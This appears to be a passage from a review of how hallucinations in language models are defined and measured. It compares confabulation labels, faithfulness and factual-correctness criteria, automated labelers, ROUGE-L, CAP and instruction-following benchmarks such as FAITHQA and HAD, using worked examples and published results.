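Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations into two types. They call an error a semantic illusion if some equivalent prompt produces the correct answer. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no equivalent prompt produces the correct answer, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

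The labels depend on a set of test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase of the question, an instruction such as "Output only the answer", and settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The paraphrases must not add hints. Let c₀ be the original prompt, V(Q) the set of other conditions for question Q, and r(c) the model's response under condition c. Every response is either correct, uncertain or a committed wrong answer. If r(c₀) is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise, the question gets one of three labels, with c ranging over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

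- **Semantic illusion:** r(c) is correct for at least one c.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** r(c) is never correct, but it is uncertain for at least one c.
- **Confabulation:** r(c) is a committed wrong answer for every c.

Suppose the question is when Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, this time with no passage supplied. The correct answer is 1843. With only two rephrasings, the possible results include:

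| Original prompt | Rephrasing A | Rephrasing B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1834" | "1840" | "1834" | Confabulation |
| "1834" | "1840" | "1843" | Semantic illusion |
| "1834" | "I don't know" | "1840" | Expressed uncertainty |
| "1834" | "I don't know" | "1843" | Semantic illusion |
| "I don't know" | "1840" | "1843" | Semantic illusion |

In the third case, the user who typed the original prompt received a confident wrong answer. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as exactly that, but their procedure labels this case expressed uncertainty because the model showed doubt when asked in different words. In the last case, the model admitted that it did not know, but the procedure labels the case semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. These labels describe how a model handles a question across many prompts, so they can misdescribe the reply that a particular user saw.

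Kim and colleagues write that low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." count as expressed uncertainty, but their formal definitions count a response as uncertain only if the model explicitly refuses or gives its answer a confidence score of zero. Under those definitions, an answer of "1834" with a stated confidence of 10% would not count as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tested the procedure on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions. They used AI tools to generate 30 paraphrases of each question and checked that these kept the meaning and gave no hints. They then tested how many paraphrases they needed, and found that labels based on about ten agreed with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. The labels were also more stable than the wording of the answers. When the researchers varied the randomness settings, the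 labels for Llama's answers agreed 85% of the time, even though its responses were identical only 34% of the time.

One correct answer is enough to class an error as a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, so adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the right answer. One correct answer is also a low bar, and for a typical semantic illusion the models answered only about four or five of the 30 paraphrases correctly.

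The test is a poor fit for classification because it requires only one correct answer in ten attempts. A model that guesses at random between two labels has a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, chance of getting at least one of ten independent attempts right. The test would therefore count nearly all of its errors as semantic illusions, even though the model didn't know the answer. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name or a date.

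### The effect of inviting doubt

A single extra instruction changed the labels considerably. In one version of the test, all the instructions asked only for an answer. In the other, Kim and colleagues added an instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the incorrectly answered questions divided as follows:

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the invitation to express doubt |
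|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The share that counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%, but this doesn't mean that the models answered the original prompts any better. If a model was already uncertain on the original prompt and never found the right answer, the question would have had the uncertainty label in both versions. At most 2% of the questions fit this case, assuming that the original replies stayed the same. For the 30% whose label changed, the original reply was a confident wrong answer, and the label changed because the model expressed doubt when invited to elsewhere.

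This affects one of the paper's main findings. Kim and colleagues tested seven hallucination detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, which gave their highest average scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty. The researchers treat this as a failure because they do not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. But the detectors scored only the model's behavior on the original prompt. In the version with the invitation, most of the replies in that group were confident and wrong, so a detector that flagged them was right by the paper's definition of hallucination. The researchers' criticism of the detectors is stronger for the version without the invitation, although only 2% of the questions had the uncertainty label there.

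The division between semantic illusions and confabulations has better support. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Some difference is unsurprising, since a model that sometimes gets a question right should be easier to correct. Still, an evaluator who wants to fix a model's errors would learn more from the two labels than from a single hallucination rate.

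Alansari and Luqman noticed that wording had a similar effect. Some models correctly denied that cracking your fingers would give you a disease, but then suggested that it might lead to arthritis. This shows that a confident error can depend on a small change in the question, although it is not strictly a semantic illusion, because "arthritis" is more specific than "disease" and the two questions are therefore not equivalent.

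### Confidence or invention?

A labeler can usually judge confidence by reading the answer. "1834" is confident and "perhaps 1834" is not, although labelers will disagree about words such as "probably". Users are more likely to check an answer that comes with a warning, so it makes sense to measure confidence when testing how safely people can rely on a model's answers.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the model made something up. A confidence rule counts wrong sums, wrong classifications and dates copied from the wrong part of a passage as hallucinations if the model states them confidently. It can also miss real inventions. Suppose a model writes, "I'm not certain, but I think Harlow and Pike showed this in a 1987 paper", and neither the researchers nor the paper exists. Under HalluScore's rules, this is a plain error because the model expressed doubt, although most people would call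 an imaginary paper a hallucination.

A rule based on invention would handle that example correctly, but labelers often cannot tell how an error arose. The model that answered "1834" might have swapped two digits, recalled the date of another event or produced a likely-looking number, and the output would be the same. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) examined a model's answers to questions about scientific papers. The researchers used an open system whose parts they could inspect, so that they could separate failures to find the right passage from hallucinations that came from the model's stored knowledge and from faulty reasoning. They write that a closed commercial system would not have allowed this.

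It is easier to tell that a model made something up when it names something that does not exist, such as a function or a paper, or adds a false detail to a correct answer. For a short wrong answer with nothing added, a labeler can reliably record only that it is wrong and whether the model expressed doubt. If the model expressed none, "confident error" is a more accurate label than "hallucination".

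## Is added information a hallucination when it is true?

Output (c) in the Lovelace example, "1843, and she was Lord Byron's daughter", is true but includes information that is not in the passage the user told the model to answer from.

Now suppose the user asks the same question without supplying a passage, and the evaluator checks the output against a stored answer, "1843", which the model never sees. The remark about Byron no longer breaks an instruction, and some users would welcome it. But the stored answer does not establish who Lovelace's father was, so a labeler who applies the faithfulness criterion will still call the output a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues measured how often automated labelers do this in open-domain tests.

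### The two criteria as formulas

They write a for the model's answer, R for the set of reference answers and c for one claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. The two criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]
- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

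Each expression equals 1 (hallucination) if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formulas restate the criteria defined earlier, except that a false claim that does not contradict the reference now counts as a hallucination only if it is verifiable, meaning a specific detail such as a date, name or place.

With "1843" as the only reference, the criteria agree on three kinds of answer and differ on the fourth:

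| Answer | Kind | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1843." | Correct core answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| "1843, in Paris." | Correct core answer, false addition | 1 | 1 |
| "1834." | Wrong core answer | 1 | 1 |
| "1843, and she was Lord Byron's daughter." | Correct core answer, true addition | 1 | 0 |

y_faith and y_fact can also differ when an addition is vague. In "1843, to some interest", the added phrase "to some interest" is unsupported, so y_faith is 1, but it is too vague to check, so y_fact is 0.

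Under both formulas, one bad claim is enough to flag the whole answer. This makes the faithfulness criterion very strict when the reference is short. If the reference is just a year and the model writes a paragraph, nearly everything in the paragraph is unsupported.

### An experiment with 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues selected 300 questions, about a hundred each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require the model to combine several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labeled all of them by the factual-correctness criterion and could look up details that the reference did not settle. This annotator found hallucinations in 401 answers and passed the other 499. A second annotator labeled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two gave the kappa of 0.808 mentioned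 earlier.

Seven language models then labeled the same answers, each using several prompts. The first prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The second used the factual-correctness criterion, explained that correct details missing from the reference are not hallucinations, and included the ordered questions and the exemption for vague answers.

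The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers, of which the annotator flagged 134. A false positive is an answer that the automated labeler flagged but the annotator passed, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Automated labeler | Kappa, first prompt | Kappa, second prompt | False positives, first → second | False negatives, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
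| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

Changing the prompt made the largest difference for GPT-5.4 and a small one for Claude Opus 4.7, although both were among the most capable models in the study. GPT-5.4's result with the first prompt was even more extreme on Mistral-7B's answers. It flagged 297 of the 300, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed, and its kappa was 0.021.

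These count as errors only under the annotator's criterion. The first prompt's instruction was to flag unsupported claims, and GPT-5.4 seems to have done exactly that. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator more often, probably because it interpreted the prompt less literally, though the study does not establish why the two models differed. With the first prompt, an evaluator would have reported a hallucination rate for Llama-3-8B of 81% using GPT-5.4 as the labeler and 48% using Claude Opus 4.7.

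Every labeler in the table missed more hallucinations with the second prompt, but for most of them the drop in false positives more than made up for this. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers. It had passed a preliminary check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could apply the rule to easy examples but not reliably to real answers. A third, longer prompt with more rules for special cases did not consistently improve the results.

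### Criterion or prompt format?

The second prompt was also longer and more structured than the first, which could have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts. One put the faithfulness criterion into the structured format, with numbered rules and ordered questions. The other stated the factual-correctness criterion briefly, including the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini labeled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts:

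| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Kappa 0.409, 266 false positives | Kappa 0.305, 317 false positives |
| Factual correctness | Kappa 0.714, 60 false positives | Kappa 0.739, 56 false positives |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 in the short format and by 0.434 in the structured one. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt raised it by only 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.053). Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement, perhaps because GPT-5-mini then applied the rule more thoroughly.

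Even with the control, the two policies have different rules about what the labeler may consult. Both faithfulness prompts told the labeler not to use outside knowledge, which a labeler needs to recognize a true addition. The experiment therefore compares each policy as a whole, including its rule about what the labeler may consult.

### Removing the additions

Something other than added information could still have caused the false positives, so the researchers also edited the answers. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reduce each one to its core. The model could delete words but not add or reorder them. Human checkers rejected two of the results, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

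GPT-5-mini then labeled both versions with the first prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). After shortening, 45 of the flagged answers passed, and 4 that had passed were flagged.

One question was which former US president is known for supporting Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. The reference answer was "Jimmy Carter". The model named Carter but added that he was the 39th president, had been involved since 1984 and had taken part in more than 4,000 builds. GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer but passed the name on its own.

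GPT-5-mini still flagged 32 shortened answers, and the reason is less clear. The checkers confirmed that the core answer was the same in both versions but did not confirm that every addition was gone, so some of the 32 may still have contained unsupported details.

The Carter answer also shows why the factual-correctness criterion takes more work to apply. A labeler checking faithfulness can see at once that "Jimmy Carter" does not support the number of builds, while one checking factual correctness has to find out whether the number is right. The researchers did not record how often their annotators looked up such details.

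Automated labelers disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. With the second prompt, the three that agreed with the annotator most overall disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of the 258 answers, out of 900, that hit a length limit and stopped mid-text.

The study used only English questions with short references, and all the answers came from small models released in 2024. The main results also depend on one annotator's labels. No person labeled the answers by the faithfulness criterion, so it is unknown how well GPT-5.4's first set of labels would have matched a person's labels under the same criterion.

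### Entailment tests and word overlap

Evaluators also use cheaper automated labelers, many of which implicitly apply the faithfulness criterion. One kind is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Valjakka and colleagues tested one that flagged any answer whose probability of following from the reference was below 0.5. Of its 474 errors, 468 were false positives. It flagged about 94% of the answers that the annotator had passed, and its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053 for the three sets of answers.

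This is predictable when the test's references are short, since even a perfect entailment model would flag output (c) if the reference were only "1843". Lowering the cutoff to 0.01, the best value for this data, raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395.

Another common method is word overlap. ROUGE-L, a score first used for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the combined length of the texts. If the reference answer is "Jimmy Carter" and a model gives a correct 50-word answer containing that name, the score is 2 × 2 / (50 + 2), or about 0.08. Four papers on hallucination detectors that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed set the cutoff for a correct answer at 0.3 or 0.5, so this answer would count as wrong under either cutoff.

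Valjakka's team instead chose the cutoffs that best matched their annotator, which were between 0.03 and 0.07. Such low cutoffs keep long correct answers from being flagged, but they also pass many wrong answers that share a word or two with the reference. On Llama-3-8B's answers, ROUGE-L then missed 70 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 15 answers. No cutoff can fix this, because ROUGE-L does not distinguish an addition from an error.

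### Separate scores for correctness and support

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues had noticed the problem with long answers several years earlier. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), they tested four models that answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. In one example, a user asks where the band One Direction is from, and the stored answer is "London, England". GPT-3.5 gave that answer but also mentioned Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The addition was correct, but the supplied text did not support it.

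They proposed judging correctness and faithfulness separately. Correctness depends only on the part of the output that answers the question, while faithfulness requires the supplied passage to support everything in the output. They did not try to judge whether additions were true, because this is difficult without a complete source of facts to check against.

Human annotators judged 1,200 outputs for correctness and accepted 961. A test requiring an exact match with the stored answer would have accepted only 22% of those 961. Of 448 correct outputs that scored poorly on a word-overlap measure, 60.81% did so because the model gave a more elaborate answer than the stored one. Annotators also judged 544 outputs for faithfulness and found 85.3% fully supported by the passage, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported.

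Adlakha and colleagues also recommended a simple automated score for each judgment. Recall is the share of words in the stored answer that appear in the output. K-Precision is the share of words in the output that appear in the supplied passage. Both are easy to calculate for the Lovelace outputs, with the original passage restored:

| Output | Recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "1843." | 1 | 1 |
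| (b) "1834." | 0 | 0 |
| (c) "1843, and she was Lord Byron's daughter." | 1 | 1/7, or 0.14 |
| (d) "1843, in Paris." | 1 | 2/3, or 0.67 |

Recall correctly separates the output with the wrong year from the other three and ignores the additions. K-Precision is lower for both outputs that contain an addition, but the false addition scores much better than the true one, only because it is shorter and the word "in" happens to occur in the passage. On real outputs, K-Precision correlated moderately with the annotators' judgments, at about 0.50, close to the 0.55 for GPT-4 as an automated labeler.

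By these scores, the models that answered best were often the least faithful. On questions taken from Google searches, Llama-2 had a recall of 59.3% and a K-Precision of 69.4%. Flan-T5, which gave much shorter answers, had 54.0% and 94.0%. The pattern did not hold on HotpotQA, where Flan-T5 led on both scores, possibly because its training had included questions from that set. K-Precision penalizes a model for using its own words, so part of the gap may reflect wording rather than unsupported claims.

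An evaluator who makes two judgments can tell a wrong answer from a correct answer with additions. But (c) and (d) still get the same two labels, "correct" and "partly supported", even though only one contains a falsehood.

### Eight classes of answer

A more recent scheme does separate (c) from (d). Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers to open-ended questions into eight classes according to how they relate to a stored answer. The examples below are for the question about Lovelace, except where no suitable answer exists:

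| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the stored answer | "1843" |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in different words | "Eighteen forty-three" |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | "Rome, Oslo and Madrid", if the user asked for any three European cities |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct answer with extra true information | Output (c) |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | "In the nineteenth century" |
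| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct answer with extra false information | Output (d) |
| Invalid | Wrong answer | "1834" |
| Contradictory | Explicitly contradicts the stored answer or the question's premise | "She never published them" |

The classes are ordered roughly from best to worst. The first three share the top rank, and an answer with a true addition ranks equal to them or just below. An answer with a false addition ranks below a partial answer but above a wrong one.

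This scheme has the category that the earlier forms lacked. A plain wrong answer is "invalid", while a correct answer to which the model has added something false is "overinclusive-invalid", which Yotkova and colleagues describe as contamination by hallucinated content. The boundary between the last two classes is less clear, because "1834" also contradicts "1843" in the ordinary sense.

### Scoring the eight classes automatically

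Yotkova and colleagues also developed an automated score, Context-Aware Precision or CAP, which is meant to follow this ranking. A small language model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Ada Lovelace published her notes in 1843." An entailment model then compares the statements in both directions. For any two statements x and y, it estimates the probability that y follows from x, that y contradicts x, or that neither is the case, which it calls neutral. CAP combines these probabilities as follows, where g is the statement made from the stored answer and p the one made from the model's answer:

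D(x → y) = P_entailment(x → y) + λ · P_neutral(x → y)

CAP = α · D(g → p) + (1 − α) · D(p → g)

The researchers set λ to 0.30, so a neutral result earns partial credit. They set α to 0.85, so most of the score comes from the first direction, which is whether the model's answer follows from the stored one.

Take output (c), and suppose that the entailment model gives these probabilities, which are made up for illustration. From the stored answer to the output, they are 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, because the year alone leaves open who Lovelace's father was. In the other direction, they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, because anyone who accepts the longer statement must accept the year. Then:

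- D(g → p) = 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.32
- D(p → g) = 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.983
- CAP = 0.85 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 0.983 = 0.42

The calculation for (d) could be exactly the same, because the year 1843 doesn't determine where Lovelace published her notes or who her father was. CAP can score the two outputs differently only if the entailment model has learned enough about the world to treat Paris as a possible error. If the model then moved some probability from neutral to contradiction, giving 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38 in the first direction, the score for (d) would fall to 0.32.

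The test results fit this explanation. The researchers report an AUC for pairs of classes, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the better class scores higher than one from the worse class, so 50% is no better than chance. CAP reached 98.24% for exact versus invalid answers, but only 69.48% for true versus false additions. The five older metrics all fell below 50% for true versus false additions, so they usually scored the false addition higher. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L cannot check truth, so the difference in their scores must come from the length or wording of the additions.

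CAP also ranks partial answers much too high. "In the nineteenth century" follows from "1843", so it scores well in the direction that carries 85% of the weight. With similarly confident probabilities, its score would be about 0.88, more than twice the score for (c). The intended ranking puts the true addition above the partial answer, but CAP did so only 16% of the time in the test data. The SHROOM guidelines have a similar asymmetry.

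The test answers were also artificial. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them using a separate instruction for each class, such as adding one short false detail to the stored answer. Human annotators relabeled 1,638 of the 8,827 examples, and their labels agreed with the intended classes at a kappa of 0.779.

### How often are additions true?

If nearly all additions were false, the choice of criterion would matter little, because both criteria would flag them. The available counts differ widely.

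Yotkova and colleagues also collected real answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B to 1,000 questions, mostly from school and college subjects. The prompt told the models not to elaborate, but many still did. Annotators labeled 552 answers overinclusive-valid, meaning correct with true additions, and only 29 overinclusive-invalid, meaning correct with false additions. The additions were therefore true in 95% of the correct answers that had them. Each answer had only one annotator, who may have missed some false details.

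In one study of summaries, by contrast, about half of the added details were true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 800 summaries that BART, an early summarization model, produced from BBC articles. The summaries contained 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items. The articles did not support 862 of these, not counting a few that misused a detail from the article. Of the 862, 441 were true and 421 were counted as false. The researchers counted an item as false if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it, so the real share of true additions may be somewhat higher.

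A labeler who treats every addition as a falsehood would therefore mislabel about half the additions in BART's summaries and nearly all of those in the short factual answers. Newer models may well do better than BART on summaries, but they also write about subjects much harder to check than school science.

### When a true addition is a fault

Some users need to know only what a source contains. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarize a witness statement, and the model adds the date of the accident from a newspaper report. Even if the date is right, the summary attributes to the witness something they did not say. Relying on it in court could badly embarrass the lawyer.

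Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, give more general reasons for strictness. Their dataset covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. They label information that the documents don't mention as a hallucination even if it may be true, such as the name of a local officer or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their stored knowledge is out of date, and that developers of these systems usually tell the model not to add unsupported facts.

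This argument holds even when some additions are true. A user who trusts the documents can check a supported claim by reading them, but has to look elsewhere to check an unsupported one. Adlakha and colleagues add that a model is easier to update if it keeps to its passages, since an operator can change its answers by changing the passages. Some newer datasets are labeled on the same principle. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sentence of an answer against the supplied text, and they count sentences marked "Not Mentioned" as unfaithful, along with those marked "Contradicted".

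Strict instructions can also make a model less useful. When Adlakha and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, it gave that reply to 98.4% of the Google search questions that came with an irrelevant passage, but also to 47.4% of those that came with the right passage.

True additions are easiest to justify when the reader needs background. In one BBC article that Cao and colleagues studied, Jean-Claude Juncker appears only as "Mr Juncker". BART's summary expands this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps a reader who does not know the name. Ji and colleagues also noted that such additions could improve a summary.

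Evaluators can record true additions without treating them like falsehoods. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of labeled summaries, has a category for "benign" hallucinations, which are clearly absent from the source but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or welcome them. Output (c) would probably be benign, while (d) would be "unwanted". Niu and colleagues use a single hallucination label but add a second tag, "implicit_true", to additions that may be true, so that other researchers can exclude them from the count.

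The arguments for strictness apply only when someone gave the model a source and wanted it to stay within that source. An open-domain question with a stored answer of one or two words is different. The stored answer helps the evaluator recognize a correct reply, and nobody asked the model to say only that much. Factual correctness is the better criterion for such a test, even though someone must check the additions. When the model is given a text, the right criterion depends on the request. Mentioning Lord Byron would be unacceptable in a reply to "what does this passage tell us about her notes?" but might be acceptable in a reply to "use this passage to help me introduce Ada Lovelace."

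## Is failing to follow the instruction a hallucination?

Wrong answers and additions both contain claims that a labeler can check. An output can also fail because it ignores the request, even if every claim in it is true and supported. Some researchers count this as a kind of hallucination, while others record it separately as a failure to follow instructions.

### Where the broad definition comes from

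The broad definition owes much to a survey. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. They then divided the faithfulness type into:

- instruction inconsistency, where the output departs from what the user told the model to do
- context inconsistency, where it conflicts with material the user supplied
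- logical inconsistency, where it contradicts itself

In one example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish. The model answers in English that the capital is Paris. This is true, so a fact-checker would find no error.

Earlier definitions of hallucination were based on comparing the output with a source document. Huang and colleagues extended the comparison to the instruction because people now use language models mainly by telling them what to do. They count only unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so a refusal to help build a weapon is not a hallucination. But read literally, their definition would include a mistaken refusal of a harmless request, even though "I can't help with that" contains nothing made up.

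Later work kept the category but did not always classify it the same way. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) repeats the three subtypes, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the translation example. *FG-PRM* (2024), which covers mathematical reasoning steps, classifies instruction inconsistency as intrinsic hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* defines faithfulness hallucination entirely as a failure to follow the user's instructions.

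*HalluClear* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a screen. An agent told to "Click on the back button on the screen" has to use that button, while one told to "Go back to the previous screen" can use any method. Returning to the right screen with a keyboard shortcut would therefore be an "instruction hallucination" in the first case but not in the second, although the agent does the same thing and makes no false claim in either.

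### Measuring ignored requirements

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) turns the broad definition into a test. It uses the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that omits part of a request or misinterprets it, for example by responding to something the user never supplied. Its benchmark, FAITHQA, has 20,068 problems. Of these, 5,000 test for omission by asking the model to write a list, story or poem that meets several requirements. The other 15,068 test for misinterpretation by leaving out a text that the model needs for the task.

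Their main example of omission is a request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world. GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan and adds that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues consider this answer factually accurate but hallucinated, because the model ignored the requirement that the explorers be from Spain. The example is less clear than they suggest, because naming Magellan is also a factual mistake. He died in the Philippines before his expedition completed its voyage.

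To score an answer, GPT-4o first checks that the request includes everything needed to carry it out. It then splits the request into short requirements and sorts them by importance. Requirements about location, time, subject and action are mandatory, those about quantity and other qualifiers are important, and the rest are optional. Finally, GPT-4o marks each requirement as satisfied or not. The result, called the Constraint Score, is:

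CS = 10 × (3m + 2i + o) / (3M + 2I + O)

M, I and O are the numbers of mandatory, important and optional requirements, and m, i and o are how many of each the answer satisfies. A score of at least 9 indicates strong adherence, but an answer counts as free of hallucination only if it scores 10.

The request about explorers could be split like this:

| Requirement | Type | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
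| Give a list | Action | 3 | Yes |
| Name explorers | Subject | 3 | Yes |
| From Spain | Location | 3 | No |
| Sailed around the world | Qualifier | 2 | Yes |
| Three of them | Quantity | 2 | Yes |

The score is 10 × 10/13, or 7.7. If GPT-4o classed "from Spain" as a qualifier instead, the total weight would be 12 and the score would rise to 8.3.

The score also can't show why an answer missed a requirement. In the formal definition, an intent hallucination occurs when the model works from a different set of requirements than the user gave. But a model could work from the right requirements, including the one to name only Spaniards, and still list Magellan because it had his nationality wrong. That answer would get the same score. GPT-4o's remark about Portugal suggests that it had his nationality right in this case, but most answers don't include such a remark.

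### Results on FAITHQA

Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on random samples of the questions, because running the full set would have cost too much. The table shows how often four of the models gave an answer with no hallucination:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual list | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Story | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
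| Poem | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Evaluate a response, one input missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
| Relate three articles, one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarize three articles, one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

All seven models did badly when a text was missing. On the writing tasks, they often failed requirements about exact word counts or particular letters, such as a poem with eight words in every line. These are real failures, but "hallucination" is a strange name for putting one word too many in a line.

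Hao and colleagues conclude that performance consistently falls as the number of requirements rises. Their results for stories fit this conclusion, with GPT-4o meeting every requirement in 53% of the easier stories and 22% of the harder ones. The results for factual lists are mixed, as Llama 3 70B did better on the harder lists about culture (66% against 48%) and history (63% against 52%). The harder lists also covered less familiar subjects, so even where performance fell, the number of requirements may not have been the only cause.

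Hao and colleagues also checked the facts in the flawed lists, but they describe the results inconsistently. They define the published rate as the share of flawed answers that were factually accurate, yet interpret it as the share that were inaccurate. For GPT-4o, the rate ranged from 30% to 63.5% across subjects and difficulty levels. Under either reading, at least 30% of its flawed lists in every group were accurate, so checking only for false statements would have missed them.

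Student raters scored 1,000 of the answers to the list and writing tasks. The Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50 against their scores, a typical difference of about 0.7 points. When GPT-4o rated each answer directly on a ten-point scale, the error was 4.72, a typical difference of about 2.2 points. But this comparison favored the Constraint Score because the students were told to calculate it too. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can apply the scoring procedure much as people do. It does not show that people would call the low-scoring answers hallucinations, and none of the 1,000 answers came from the tasks with missing texts.

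### Additions and omissions under one heading

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed classification, with eleven kinds of hallucination. Two of them are failures to follow the instruction. In "task type inconsistency", the model does a different task, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers instead of adding them up. In "task requirement inconsistency", it does the right task but breaks a requirement about format, length, subject or tone.

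A separate heading covers inconsistency with the supplied material. It includes contradictions, "baseless information" and "information omission". Xu and colleagues illustrate the last two with the same request, to correct the spelling and grammar of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe":

- **Baseless information:** The output fixes both mistakes but adds that the foe was "a squirrel perched confidently on a nearby branch".
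- **Information omission:** The output is only "The dog barked loudly", with no mention of the foe.

Both are bad corrections, but the original sentence supports everything in the second. The SHROOM guidelines would call it undergeneration and not a hallucination.

To create training data, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct outputs and told it to insert one error of a chosen type into each. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria, and 82.3% passed. The team trained detectors on about 90,000 examples. The main detector is based on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters.

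For the test set, two of the researchers independently checked each of 1,240 altered outputs. They agreed on 80.56% of them, and 66.37% met the criteria. Editing some of the rest brought the total to 1,124 outputs with errors, and the researchers added 1,124 correct ones. The main detector's results for five of the eleven categories are below. The F1 score combines the share of examples the detector found with the share of its labels that were right, and a perfect score is 100. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

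| Category | Examples | Found | Times the detector used the label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | 40 | 35 | 71 | 63.1 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | 102 | 45 | 89 | 47.1 |
| Contradiction with input | 150 | 95 | 116 | 71.4 |
| Baseless information | 127 | 106 | 123 | 84.8 |
| Information omission | 95 | 64 | 86 | 70.7 |

The detector was best at finding additions and missed more than half of the broken requirements. About half of its labels for each kind of instruction breach were wrong. Its 89.1% accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it only measures how often the detector distinguished outputs with some kind of hallucination from clean ones.

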